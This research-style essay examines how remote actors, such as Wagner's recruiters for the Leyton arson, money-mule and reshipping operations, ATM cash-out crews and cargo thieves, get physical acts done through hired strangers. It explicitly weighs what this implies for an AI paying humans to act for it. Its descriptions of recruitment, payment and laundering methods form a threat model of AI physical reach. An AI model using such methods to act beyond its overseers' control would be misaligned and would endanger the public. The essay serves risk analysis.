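# What fully remote actors have achieved in the physical world through hired humans

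## What does it mean to act in the physical world from a distance?

People can pay someone else to act for them in a place they cannot or will not go to. Criminal gangs, fraud rings and intelligence services now often hire people they have never met and message them orders to carry cash, post parcels, photograph buildings or burn them down. An AI system starts from much the same position, because it has no hands but can send messages and, if someone gives it access to an account, money. AI safety activists have often warned, in the news outlet Semafor's summary, that a disembodied AI could still threaten humanity by paying humans to work for it. What people have managed to do from a similar position bears on that warning.

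The *remote principal* is the person, group or AI that wants a physical act done and directs it only through communications and payments. The *proxy* is the person who carries out the act, whether or not for pay. A proxy is *witting* if they know the true purpose of the task and *unwitting* otherwise. Many principals use a *handler*, who recruits, instructs and pays proxies on the principal's behalf. Some also have a *trusted local*, someone near the target whom the principal already knows or controls and who supervises, trains or supplies the proxies.

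Europol, the European Union's police agency, divides the trade in hired violence along similar lines. According to ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People*, it distinguishes four roles: an instigator who orders and finances the crime, usually from another country; a recruiter; an enabler who arranges tools and logistics; and a perpetrator. The enabler's role needs the closest look in each case, because the enabler may work online from abroad or help the perpetrator in person, for example by bringing a van.

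*Physical reach* is the range of physical results that a principal can reliably bring about through proxies. In principle it is wide. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal paper on AI agents that commit crimes through hired people, points out that an agent that hires a human gains that human's five senses and ability to drive cars and move objects. This assumes that the human is competent and willing. A principal's actual reach depends on how often a stranger turns up and does the job as asked.

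### The six steps of a proxy operation

To act through a proxy, a principal has to obtain money, find a person, instruct them, check the work, pay them, and be able to continue if the proxy is arrested. One well-documented case shows all six steps. Late on 20 March 2024, hired men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, from which two firms shipped goods to Ukraine. According to the Central Criminal Court's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), the Wagner Group commissioned the attack. Wagner, a Russian private military company, had come under the Russian leadership's direct control in 2023. Sixty firefighters attended the fire, which caused about £1.3 million in damage.

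Wagner had a state behind it, so getting money was probably the easiest step. But even state-backed operations may have to apply for funds. The sentencing remarks in *R v Roussev and others* (Hilliard, 2025), on a spy ring that worked for Russia from England, quote an intermediary who was applying for a budget of €1 million to find and seize one man.

Finding a person to hire has traditionally been slow. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, says security planners usually assume that attackers must look for human helpers on dark-web forums, in encrypted chats or through personal networks, which limits how much they can do and how fast. Wagner instead advertised on a Telegram channel that served as its mouthpiece and had over 500,000 subscribers. In 2023 and 2024, the channel carried at least eight advertisements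 inviting people in Europe to write to an account named Privet Bot. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had joined another Wagner channel in June 2023 and was soon in touch with that account. After Earl, recruitment went largely through people who knew each other. Earl offered the job to a contact, Jake Reeves, who brought in a friend from college, Nii Mensah. Mensah invited two more men, one of whom found a driver through his mother.

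Mensah received little instruction beyond pictures of the site and made the plan himself, which the court describes as three men and a car. A principal who delegates like this saves effort but loses control over how the job goes, and Wagner seems to have regretted it. Privet Bot later told Earl that the next fire would need advance approval, including of its place and time.

Checking a fire from abroad is fairly easy. Mensah streamed it live to Earl and then watched the news break online. Principals sometimes send someone else to check as well. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a running count of Russian-sponsored attacks in Europe by the research foundation ICCT, records that after an attempted arson in Lithuania in September 2024, the network behind it sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Proxies have reasons to exaggerate. Earl inflated his contacts and experience,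 and the court noted that some replies from the Russian accounts suggested the people behind them could tell. Orlin Roussev, who ran the spy ring in England, said in his plea that he had proposed harming targets to please Russia.

Payment comes next, and the proxy bears most of the risk. Wagner's people thought the Leyton fire was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered £20,000, and the court found no evidence that the money ever arrived. Mensah and Reeves spent weeks chasing it, but both were still ready to consider another job.

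Police arrested Earl on 10 April, three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah the following week. The principal stayed free, and the court noted that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". But its next project in London, to set fire to two businesses in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident, did not go ahead. The sixth step therefore has two parts, staying free and keeping the work going, and a principal can manage the first without the second.

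### Three levels of remoteness

Many famous cases of remote direction involved a reliable person on site. A three-level scale separates these cases from fully remote ones.

- Level 1, fully remote: the principal directs everything from start to finish without a trusted local and without meeting anyone, as the Wagner accounts did when they commissioned the Leyton fire through Earl.
- Level 2, remote with a trusted local: Jan Marsalek, a fugitive from the collapse of the payments company Wirecard, sent instructions by message to Roussev in Great Yarmouth, who tasked, paid and equipped five other people.
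- Level 3, remote from the target only: scam operations in Southeast Asia reach their victims online, but at least 300,000 people work in them, according to UN News (2026), most of them in the Mekong region.

The trusted local in the second case made a large difference. Between 2020 and 2023 Roussev's group followed the journalist Christo Grozev through Austria, Spain and Montenegro, rented premises opposite his home, and prepared to intercept phone signals at an American base in Germany. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK to justice* lists 221 mobile phones, 11 drones and 75 passports and other identity documents among what police seized. Somebody had to store all this, keep it working and hand it out. In Montenegro members of the ring also met a Russian undercover team face to face. Counted as proof of what messages and money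 can do, the case would overstate the point badly. (Even with these advantages the group often fell short. It watched two London addresses for a Kazakh politician and apparently never saw him.)

Only level 1 matches an AI acting alone. Such an AI has no old colleague in Great Yarmouth and no staff of its own, so it would have to pay strangers for whatever principals at the other two levels get from people they already have. An AI working for an established criminal group, by contrast, can use the group's people. Even level 1 is an imperfect match, because Wagner had state money, a cause to advertise and a country where British police could not make arrests, and an AI might have none of these.

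A principal can start at one level and move to another. Earl was a stranger when he first wrote to Wagner, but by the time of the Mayfair plan he had completed one job and was becoming a trusted local, though nobody had ever met him. Repeat work like his is fairly common. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) found that more than a third of 145 people involved in sabotage, arson and similar acts had taken part in several operations. Riehle (2026) argues in *Dismissing Russian Agents as 'Disposable' Misses How Espionage Works* that Russian services have always worked this way. They give untrained recruits small tasks, train those who do well, and handle them remotely in hostile countries, formerly by radio and now by Telegram.

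Riehle is probably right that the purpose has stayed the same, but the older cases he describes in most detail would not count as level 1. Soviet officers recruited Japanese and German prisoners of war in captivity and approached West Germans who had travelled to the East. Two of the Japanese agents first reported by radio and were later handed over to an officer who met them in person. Leyton had no such meeting at the beginning or the end.

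### What the record leaves out

Most of what we know about proxies comes from those who were caught. Court records give detailed and mostly trustworthy accounts of what happened, but they are a poor sample of all cases, and different kinds of missing cases bias the sample in opposite directions.

The public record leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If a recruiter's messages go unanswered, or a recruit takes an advance and disappears, the police have no crime to investigate. A few such attempts are known from the Leyton case. The day after the fire, Earl told a contact about a warehouse in the Czech Republic "to burn for 35 thousand", and a few days later another contact claimed to be able to get there. The sentencing remarks mention no fire at that site. Ashton Evans, a drug customer of Earl's who had discussed the Mayfair job and agreed a price of £25,000, told police that he was only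 stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad cocaine. A principal abroad could not have known whether Evans was serious. These attempts are on record only because a different job succeeded and led to a trial. There may be a great many others, and leaving them out makes hiring strangers look more effective than it is.

Successes that nobody attributed are also missing, which makes remote action look less effective. ICCT knows of 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. It has added 41 since its previous report, and 29 of those date from the period that report covered, so the first count missed at least a fifth of the incidents now known from those years. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while ICCT's dataset contains 15 incidents in Germany over all four years. Some of the 320 surely had nothing to do with Russia, but investigators rarely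 identify the perpetrators, so nobody can say how many.

The people who reach court probably also differ from those who do not. About half of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards. This arguably makes them harder to catch, in which case the true share of travellers is higher. Research on contract killing has the same difficulty. Pacific Standard's *How Do Hitmen Operate?* describes a study by criminologists in Birmingham, who searched British cases from 1974 to 2013 and found 27 completed or attempted contract killings. The typical killer was cheap, inexperienced and often clumsy. The researchers conceded that killers still at large might look very different, and that some killings might have passed as natural deaths. The magazine argued that without those cases nobody can speak of an average hitman.

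That objection also applies to remote principals, at least for rates, so dividing successes by prosecutions doesn't tell us much. A single court case can still show that something is possible, roughly what it cost and where it went wrong. When the same fault recurs in cases with different principals, it is unlikely to be an accident of who got caught. Datasets also need care because they mix the levels. ICCT counts a group of Serbians who reportedly received training in person and Ukrainian refugees recruited by someone they had known before the war, though neither group fits level 1.

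### Pay, belief and coercion

Proxies act for pay, out of belief, or because someone has forced or deceived them. ICCT calls pay the single most important motive in the European sabotage cases. It found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in only 26 of the 172 perpetrators it studied (15 percent), and most of those 26 were also willing to take money. Hilliard reached a similar view of Roussev's ring, in which one member received at least €149,978 and another just over €12,000.

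Motives are hard to judge from outside. ICCT places Earl's group among the believers, but the judge who heard the evidence thought that Earl's approval of Russia "may have been role play" and attributed the crime mainly to greed. Reeves, Mensah and the two others did not know whom they were working for and learned the fire's purpose only afterwards. This makes them unwitting proxies in the sense used here, although they knew they were committing arson. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* quotes the head of the Metropolitan Police's counter-terrorism command, who nonetheless calls such hired men "proxies".

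Remote actors can also use deception to motivate people who don't share their cause. In one case in ICCT's data, after a first arson attempt failed, the Russian handlers posted a bounty in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

Coercion on a large scale seems to need people on the spot. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026) describes torture, food deprivation and solitary confinement, which no one can inflict by message. To recruit through belief, a principal must first find people who share a cause, or invent one for them. A principal can pay strangers who have no cause in common, and can send the money from anywhere. Most of the cases that follow therefore concern people who acted for pay, with the believers, the deceived and the coerced included for comparison.

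## How do online criminals turn stolen money into cash?

A thief who breaks into a bank account over the internet still has to turn the stolen funds into money they can keep. This step, called the *cash-out*, usually requires other people. Thieves typically hire *money mules*, who receive stolen money and pass it on, usually for a commission. Thieves have needed very large numbers of mules and have had trouble finding enough, which gives some idea of how far a remote principal can scale up.

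### Why a thief needs a mule

Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, conclude in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that a stolen password alone cannot move money irreversibly. Their argument starts from a US rule called Regulation E. If a thief moves money out of a consumer's account electronically, the consumer loses at most $50, provided they report the loss within two days of noticing it, and the bank covers the rest. If anyone with a password could send money somewhere untraceable and beyond recall, a dishonest customer could send their savings to a second account of their own, claim fraud, and have the bank replace the money. Banks offer this guarantee and stay in business, which they could not do for long if such fraud were possible.

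Banks can reverse an online transfer after the customer complains. For payments that can't be reversed, such as a Western Union transfer or a cashier's cheque, the customer has to appear in person, show identification and sign. US banks also ask for official documents and a personal visit to open an account, which makes it harder for a thief to use a false name, and they quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money.

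A money mule already has a bank account and can go to the counter in person. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the victim discovers the theft, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes the same amount back from the mule, who has kept only $900.

| | Before discovery | After discovery |
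|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Many mules are unwitting proxies who think they have found work at home handling payments for a foreign firm. The thief uses the victim's money only to make the job look genuine and to fill the mule's account long enough for the mule to send money on. The thief gains exactly what the mule loses, so in effect the thief has robbed the mule. If the mule cannot pay, one of the banks bears the loss.

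A thief can therefore take no more through a mule than the mule's bank will release. Most mules have little money, so the bank is in effect lending to them, and it has good reason to ask where a sudden deposit came from. Mules are also hard to manage. A mule who receives a large sum may keep it. One who forwards several sums quickly attracts attention, but waiting gives the victims time to notice the theft. Florêncio and Herley thought that moving money through mules was perhaps harder than stealing the passwords.

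### Were mules really the scarce part?

Florêncio and Herley's evidence dates from roughly 2007 to 2011, when stolen passwords were plentiful. Researchers who examined Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Brian Krebs, a security journalist who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gangs. At one transfer per mule, thieves would have needed some 300,000 new mules a year to empty the accounts exposed by Torpig alone. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, claimed in its 2010 security report that stolen credentials might outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.

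Thieves also chose targets by how easily they could move money out. In 2007 the four largest US financial firms by assets attracted less than 1 percent of phishing attacks, according to Florêncio and Herley, while 40 percent of phishing sites imitated PayPal. The big firms held trillions of dollars but mostly looked after savings, whereas PayPal was built for payments between strangers. Even when thieves got money out, they often lost it. In five thefts from American businesses and charities that Krebs documented, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million.

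The prices of stolen accounts are weaker evidence. Sellers asked for at most about 5 percent of the balance, and Florêncio and Herley ask why anyone who could empty an account would sell it for so little. But they also note that nobody had ever observed a completed sale and that many sellers were cheats, so the accounts may have been cheap because they were worthless. Cisco's ratio is also uncertain, because it is one company's upper estimate. But even if it was a hundred times too high, thieves had a hundred stolen accounts for every one they could empty.

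Florêncio and Herley limit their claim to thefts from US consumers, and they name fraud detection by banks as another possible bottleneck besides the shortage of mules. The two are hard to tell apart, since better detection uses up mules faster. In either case, thieves were short of people with bank accounts who would do as a stranger asked, and the theft itself, which a thief can automate and do from anywhere, was not the bottleneck.

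### Forty million dollars in ten hours

Some hackers got round the shortage by withdrawing money from cash machines without using a mule's bank account. In what criminals called "unlimited operations", they broke into companies that process card payments, removed the withdrawal limits on prepaid debit accounts, and sent the card data to crews around the world, who withdrew cash until someone shut the cards off.

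The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted* describes a 2013 Brooklyn indictment covering two such operations, which together took about $45 million. On 22 December 2012, crews in about 20 countries used cards from RAKBANK, in the United Arab Emirates, to make more than 4,500 withdrawals worth about $5 million. The New York crew made around 750 of these, at over 140 machines, in two hours and 25 minutes. The second operation, on 19 and 20 February 2013, used cards from the Bank of Muscat in Oman. In about ten hours, crews in 24 countries made about 36,000 withdrawals, or roughly one per second, and took about $40 million.

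The principal organiser was a Turkish hacker, Ercan Findikoglu. He had run a similar operation in February 2011 that took about $10 million in 18 countries, according to the department's *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years For Computer Intrusion*. He and his partners sent the data to what prosecutors call "trusted associates", who made the cards and handed them out to their own crews. This is level 2 on the three-level scale (remote with a trusted local in each place).

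The hackers still had access to the card processors' systems and watched the withdrawals as they happened, so a crew leader could hardly lie about the total. But they relied on the crews to return the cash. A few days after the second operation, one member of the New York crew packed about $800,000 into luggage, and others took it by bus to Florida for the crew's leader, 23-year-old Alberto Yusi Lajud-Peña. The department's *Five New Arrests In $45 Million International Cyberheist Case* describes this trip and reports that most of the New York money went back to the organisers. If the organisers had hired strangers, they would have seen $2.4 million leave the city's machines in one night but could not have forced anyone to hand it over.

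Prosecutors charged 14 people in the New York crew, which took about $2.8 million in the two operations. That is about $200,000 per known member, roughly twenty times what Krebs thought a mule was worth. By early May 2013, police had arrested seven of the first eight defendants, and the eighth, Lajud-Peña, had reportedly been murdered in the Dominican Republic. Two of the crew were sentenced to 34 and 22 months in prison, according to the department's *Three Members Of New York Cell Of International Cybercrime Organization Sentenced*. Findikoglu was sentenced to eight years and ordered to repay $55 million.

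A gang in Japan worked even faster, withdrawing ¥1.86 billion (about $18 million) in two and a half hours on 15 May 2016. People used forged cards at about 1,400 convenience-store cash machines in 17 prefectures. The card data came from Standard Bank in South Africa, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Japan ATM heist larger than first reported* (2016). By September 2017 police had arrested more than 170 people, according to The Tokyo Reporter's *Chiba cops nab 2 women in ¥1.8 billion ATM heist* (2017). Early accounts, such as TechCentral's *Inside the R300m Standard Bank heist* (2016), had put the number involved at only around 100.

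Many of the people in charge belonged to established Japanese crime groups. The Japan Times' *Yakuza among 11 nabbed by Niigata police* (2016) describes one local crew of 11 men, including a senior member of a group affiliated with the Yamaguchi-gumi, the country's largest crime syndicate. They took ¥11.4 million between them, or about $10,000 each. In Tokyo, according to The Tokyo Reporter, two gang members gave a man his cards at a restaurant and later collected the cash from him. One of the two women in the 2017 arrests told police that the other had asked her to join. Whoever supplied the card data may never have been to Japan, but after that point people dealt with each other in person.

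These operations depended on local leaders more than most. The cards worked for only a few hours, so every crew had to be ready at the same moment with cards in hand. A principal who hires strangers one at a time can tolerate a few who turn up late or not at all if the job can be tried again another day, but these jobs could not.

### Has the shortage of mules eased?

Florêncio and Herley's reasoning rests on the bank's ability to take money back. That protection is weaker when a scammer persuades the victim to send the money, because Regulation E deals with unauthorised transfers and the victim has authorised this one. Such scams have grown greatly, and RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* (2026), a commentary by Tom Robinson, puts worldwide losses in 2025 at an estimated $442 billion. If the victim pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse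 the payment, so the thief may not need a mule.

Instant bank payments have probably helped thieves less. In 2010, US rules gave banks up to two business days to make many deposits available. An instant payment arrives in seconds, so a mule has more time to pass the money on before anyone notices. But the thief still needs an account, and a real person usually has to open it. According to Eurojust (2025), the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, a Romanian group that police broke up in April 2025 had recruited hundreds of mules and sent them to the United Kingdom to open accounts. The group made at least €3 million from a fraud that dated back to 2018 and used fake business emails. That is something like €10,000 a mule, close to Krebs's estimate from 2010. The group laundered part of the money from Romania, but it mostly still paid for people to travel.

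Cryptocurrency has made a larger difference. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, or about $44 million a day. These networks went from using a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Another firm, TRM Labs, puts the networks' volume at over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. The firms must be counting different things, and both figures are rough.

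The networks can absorb so much money partly because they have willing buyers. Wealthy people who want to move money past China's capital controls supply much of the ready cash, which crime groups in Europe and North America use, Peña Gholam explains in *Chainalysis: Crypto Money Laundering Surged to $82 Billion in 2025*.

Chainalysis distinguishes six kinds of laundering service, and its analysis, carried by Asia Times, notes that some networks still rely on large numbers of mules to get money through mainstream cryptocurrency exchanges. Sellers of "Black U", which is illicit cryptocurrency sold at a discount, reached $1 billion in volume within 236 days, while mule networks took longer, according to Union of Arab Banks' *Chinese-Language Money Laundering Networks Processed $16.1B in Illicit Crypto*. The difference would make sense if finding people were still the slow part of running a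 mule network, but a service may also grow faster because it starts in a bigger market.

The limit has loosened considerably since 2012, mostly because a thief can now pay a network that already has mules to cash out the money, instead of having to find, instruct and check people. The thief can be fully remote, but the network often can't be, because somebody still has to recruit the mules and handle the cash.

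### Scam compounds and the markets that supply them

Much of the demand for these services comes from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. These are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad by phone and online. The industry expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic, when crime syndicates took over empty hotels and resorts, according to RUSI.

The compounds are level 3 operations, remote only from their victims. They need buildings, guards, and housing and food for a large workforce. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, reports in *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) that one compound, #8 Park, had a branch of a payments company on site, and that the compound's administrators made the company's service mandatory there. The sums that compounds steal are therefore a poor guide to what an actor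 with no premises or staff could do.

The markets that supply the compounds are more relevant, since anyone with a chat account and some cryptocurrency can buy from them. A *guarantee market* is a network of groups on the messaging app Telegram where thousands of merchants sell personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering. Some have sold the electrified shackles that compounds use on their workers. Each merchant leaves a deposit, which the market can use to compensate a customer if the merchant does not deliver. Customers pay in USDT, a cryptocurrency that its issuer, Tether, pegs to the US dollar.

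The deposit solves a problem that Florêncio and Herley thought would keep the criminal economy small. Thieves cannot sue each other, they argued, so dealing with strangers is "fraught with risk". On a guarantee market, a buyer can deal with an unknown merchant by trusting the market, which has a business to lose. This partly replaces the trusted local a remote principal would otherwise need. It works best for services whose results a buyer can verify on a screen, such as laundering, where the buyer can see whether the money has arrived.

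The largest of these markets was Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. RUSI estimates its transactions since 2021 at $31 billion or more, compared with about $1 billion for AlphaBay and $216 million for Silk Road, two well-known illegal markets of the previous decade. The group's payments company, Huione Pay, processed at least another $103 billion in USDT. AML Intelligence (2025) reports that US officials attribute a much smaller sum directly to crime, with at least $4 billion laundered by the group between August 2021 and January 2025.

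In May 2025 FinCEN proposed to cut Huione Group off from US banks. Telegram then banned thousands of channels belonging to the group's market, which Huione had renamed Haowang Guarantee the previous October. Huione announced the market's closure and directed customers to Tudou Guarantee, a market in which it had bought a stake. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Three rivals then each claimed to have acquired it, but much of its trade went to a fourth market, Xinbi Guarantee, according to *The Tudou Succession*, by the security firm Flare.

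The guarantee market Xinbi lost its Telegram channels in May 2025 and opened new ones. Its inflows nearly doubled over the rest of the year, to $8.9 billion, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. Telegram later decided to stop banning guarantee markets, arguing that they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. Reddick's *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (2026) reports that the main channel went offline and that the US government seized $52.8 million in cryptocurrency. That is about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover, which RUSI had earlier put at $35 million a day. Merchants can also spread their risk by using more than one market. Tajin Group, a laundering business described in Recorded Future's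 *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026), advertised on Xinbi and another market at the same time.

Huione's payments company survived for a while even though it had physical offices that could be closed. Cambodia's central bank withdrew Huione Pay's licence in March 2025. FinCEN found that by November, signs for a company called H-Pay had replaced Huione Pay's at its headquarters and several branches, and that a Huione hotline had told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. In December there was a run on H-Pay, and a note on the headquarters door offered depositors a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026. FinCEN expects the business to adopt another name, and in June it proposed extending its ban to "any successor entity".

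The people behind these businesses have proved harder to replace than the channels. In April 2026, China obtained the extradition of Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong. Like the compounds, he was in a place police could reach once a government decided to act.

### Couriers who collect from the victim

Some scammers avoid both banks and cryptocurrency by sending someone to the victim's door. In November 2025 Tokyo police announced the arrest of the alleged head of a fraud ring and six others. The ring had recruited members through social media. In one case described in Adnkronos' *Tokyo Police Arrest Fraud Group Head, 6 Others* (2025), a man posing as an official of the Japanese Bankers Association called the victim, a woman. Police linked the ring to at least 500 frauds in Tokyo and three other prefectures since February 2023, with losses of more than ¥2.2 billion, or around ¥4.4 million per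 fraud. They suspect that the money went to a crime syndicate.

Scammers can choose couriers from a much larger pool than money mules, because no bank has to trust a courier with a transfer and a cash handover is final at once. But a courier has to be in the right town on the right day, lets the victim see their face, and holds all the money until the next handover. The Tokyo police had arrested 29 people, including cash collectors, or about one for every 17 frauds. That rate is not high, and an organiser who can find new collectors on social media may accept it. But those arrested also included people who had allegedly given the instructions or handled the money.

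Scammers in the United States also persuade victims to buy gold, then send couriers to collect it. The courier may not know what is in the package, or that there is a scam. Couriers risk violence as well as arrest. In Ohio in 2024, scammers had been threatening a man by phone when a ride-hailing driver came to collect a parcel for them, and the man shot and killed the driver.

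## How do remote groups steal, sell and deliver physical goods?

A stolen card number is easier to spend than to turn into cash. Card issuers limit cash withdrawals to small sums, but they will pay a shop for a laptop, which a thief can then sell. Getting the laptop from the shop to the thief usually takes someone with a local address. Remote groups have also hired people to steal truckloads of freight and to distribute drugs. The sums range from a few million dollars a year for one parcel scheme to more than a billion for one drug market.

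### Parcels sent through other people's homes

Many American shops stopped delivering to countries such as Russia because of card fraud. Fraudsters responded by hiring Americans to receive the goods at home and post them on. Most of these *reshipping mules* were looking for part-time or home work and thought they had joined a real shipping company, which makes them unwitting proxies. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) analysed internal records from seven websites that ran such schemes between 2010 and 2015.

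Two groups of criminals share the work and the profit. An operator runs the website, recruits the mules and rents them out. The operator's customers, known as stuffers, buy goods with stolen cards and have the shops deliver them to the mules. The mule repackages each item, which some sites also require the mule to photograph, and posts it with a label the criminals provide. On the three sites for which Hao and colleagues had labels, at least 85 percent of the parcels went to Moscow and its surroundings.

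One operator charged 40 to 50 percent of the value of a MacBook, 35 percent for a camera and 25 percent for a baby stroller. Another, who handled cheaper goods such as clothes, charged a flat $50 to $70 per parcel. These are high fees for someone who neither stole the card nor touched the goods. The fees fit the pattern among money mules, where people who could receive the money were scarcer than stolen accounts.

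The largest site in the records used 881 mules to move 5,996 parcels for 108 stuffers in nine months. On average, each mule handled about seven parcels worth about $825 each, or some $5,600 of goods. The operator needed nearly a hundred new mules a month to keep this up.

Operators needed so many mules partly because they typically used each one for about 30 days, then cut contact just before the first payday. One site promised $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no message showing that any mule was paid. One mule asked on the second day when the first cheque would arrive, and asked again on days 30 and 35. The operator replied that the mule should first send all the remaining parcels. The mule asked once more the next day and got no answer.

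The business may have depended on cheating the mules. If the largest site took half the value of the goods, it would have earned about $2,800 per mule, and paying each one $2,500 would have left it only about $300. By not paying wages, it could keep the full $2,800 and still advertise an attractive salary. This works for a principal who can find new people every month and doesn't need any of them to become good at the job.

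Mules sometimes cheated as well. Operators asked applicants for copies of identity documents, and if a mule kept a parcel, the operator could pass the mule's details to the stuffer. The operator might also compensate the stuffer with a free shipment or up to 15 percent of the item's value. If police intercepted the parcel, the stuffer got nothing, because operators counted this among "acts of God". Operators could offer these terms because no single parcel was worth very much.

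Hao and colleagues put the annual revenue of individual sites at between $1.8 million and $7.3 million. Their figure of $1.8 billion a year for the whole trade is much less reliable, because they estimated the total number of victims from the overlap between two sites, and only three cardholders appeared on both. Two matches would have given an estimate of $2.7 billion, and four would have given about $1.35 billion. The method also assumes that a card used on one site is as likely as any other to appear on the second. If thieves tend to use up a card on one site, the true total is lower.

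The operators ran the American half of this trade entirely remotely. They communicated with mules through the website and needed no trusted local in Georgia or Florida. They did need someone to collect the parcels around Moscow and sell them, but that person ran little risk from the American police who might investigate the fraud.

### Honest drivers and stolen freight

Freight thieves can steal far more at once by using someone else's truck. A company with goods to move often hires a broker, who advertises the job online. Trucking firms bid for it, and the winner receives the collection details. The parties may never meet, so a thief who can pass for a trucking firm can win a load and choose where it goes.

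*Remote access, real cargo*, by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes hackers who broke into trucking and freight firms and used their access to bid on real shipments. Proofpoint counted nearly two dozen email campaigns in two months of 2025, the largest with more than 1,000 messages. The hackers appeared willing to attack any trucking firm that answered a fake listing, from family businesses to large companies. Proofpoint has high confidence that they were working with organised crime groups. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) dates this kind of intrusion to at least 2024.

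Thieves can also invent a trucking firm. In November 2024, two truckloads of Santo Tequila, 24,000 bottles worth more than $1 million, left Laredo, Texas, for a warehouse in Pennsylvania. According to CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year*, the logistics company had hired a trucking firm, which passed the job to two others, both of them fake. The thieves hired real drivers online, redirected them to Los Angeles, and sent the logistics company reports of a breakdown. The owners were still expecting their tequila five days after it was due.

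These drivers were nearly ideal proxies because they had the skill and an ordinary commercial reason to do the job well, and did not know they were stealing. Keith Lewis of CargoNet, a company that tracks cargo theft, said the thieves had arranged it all online. Investigators saw signs of a gang operating from Armenia.

But the theft was remote only until the tequila was delivered. One driver told detectives he had left his load at an industrial site in the San Fernando Valley. His information led them to 11,000 bottles in a warehouse in southeast Los Angeles, so somebody had apparently moved the tequila after he left. Somebody would also have had to sell it. The police never found the thieves or the second truckload. The driver's ignorance had helped the thieves at first, but it also left him with no reason to keep quiet.

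Recent indictments identify more of the people on the ground. According to the Justice Department's *Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy*, a network had stolen about $10 million of goods since March 2023, including electronics, eggs and cryptocurrency mining machines. Prosecutors say it relied on at least one "dispatcher" abroad, on drivers, facilitators and workers in the United States, and on buyers who knew the goods were stolen. This would be level 2, remote with a trusted local. When prosecutors announced the charges in June 2026, seven of the eight defendants were in custody and the eighth, from Yerevan, Armenia, was at large.

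In another case that month, hackers supplied the winning bids, and a crew in the New York area allegedly leased trucks and collected the loads themselves. The crew allegedly took nearly $5 million of goods, mostly cigarettes, in six thefts, according to WABC's *8 charged in retail theft ring involving beef, copper and more* (2026). The Justice Department's *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Cargo Theft Conspiracy* (2026) describes a smaller case in which conspirators allegedly used emails in the names of real trucking companies to win loads, and one of them obtained frozen snow crab from a warehouse in Massachusetts. None of these allegations had gone to trial when prosecutors made them, but in all three cases the thieves allegedly had their own people near the goods.

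The size of the trade is uncertain because most totals combine remote thefts with ordinary ones. CargoNet recorded 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2025, with losses of nearly $725 million (Verisk, *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 there were only 2,072 incidents, but losses were almost as high, at $718.9 million (Claims Journal, *Verisk*, 2026). The average theft with a known value was $448,456. Proofpoint quotes a National Insurance Crime Bureau estimate of $34 billion a year, nearly fifty times CargoNet's total for 2025, so the two figures must measure very different things.

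CargoNet's category of "fictitious pickups", in which criminals obtain a shipment by deception, is the closest measure of theft by impersonation. These made up 25 percent of incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). The share rose because other thefts declined. Total incidents fell by a third, from roughly 816 to 547, which implies about 147 fictitious pickups in the earlier quarter and 137 in the later one. Lewis told CBS News that thefts by remote redirection had risen 1,200 percent in four years. If he is right, most of that growth came before the past year. The fictitious pickups also include thefts by crews who turn up in person, so fully remote thefts must be fewer.

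### Drugs hidden for strangers to find

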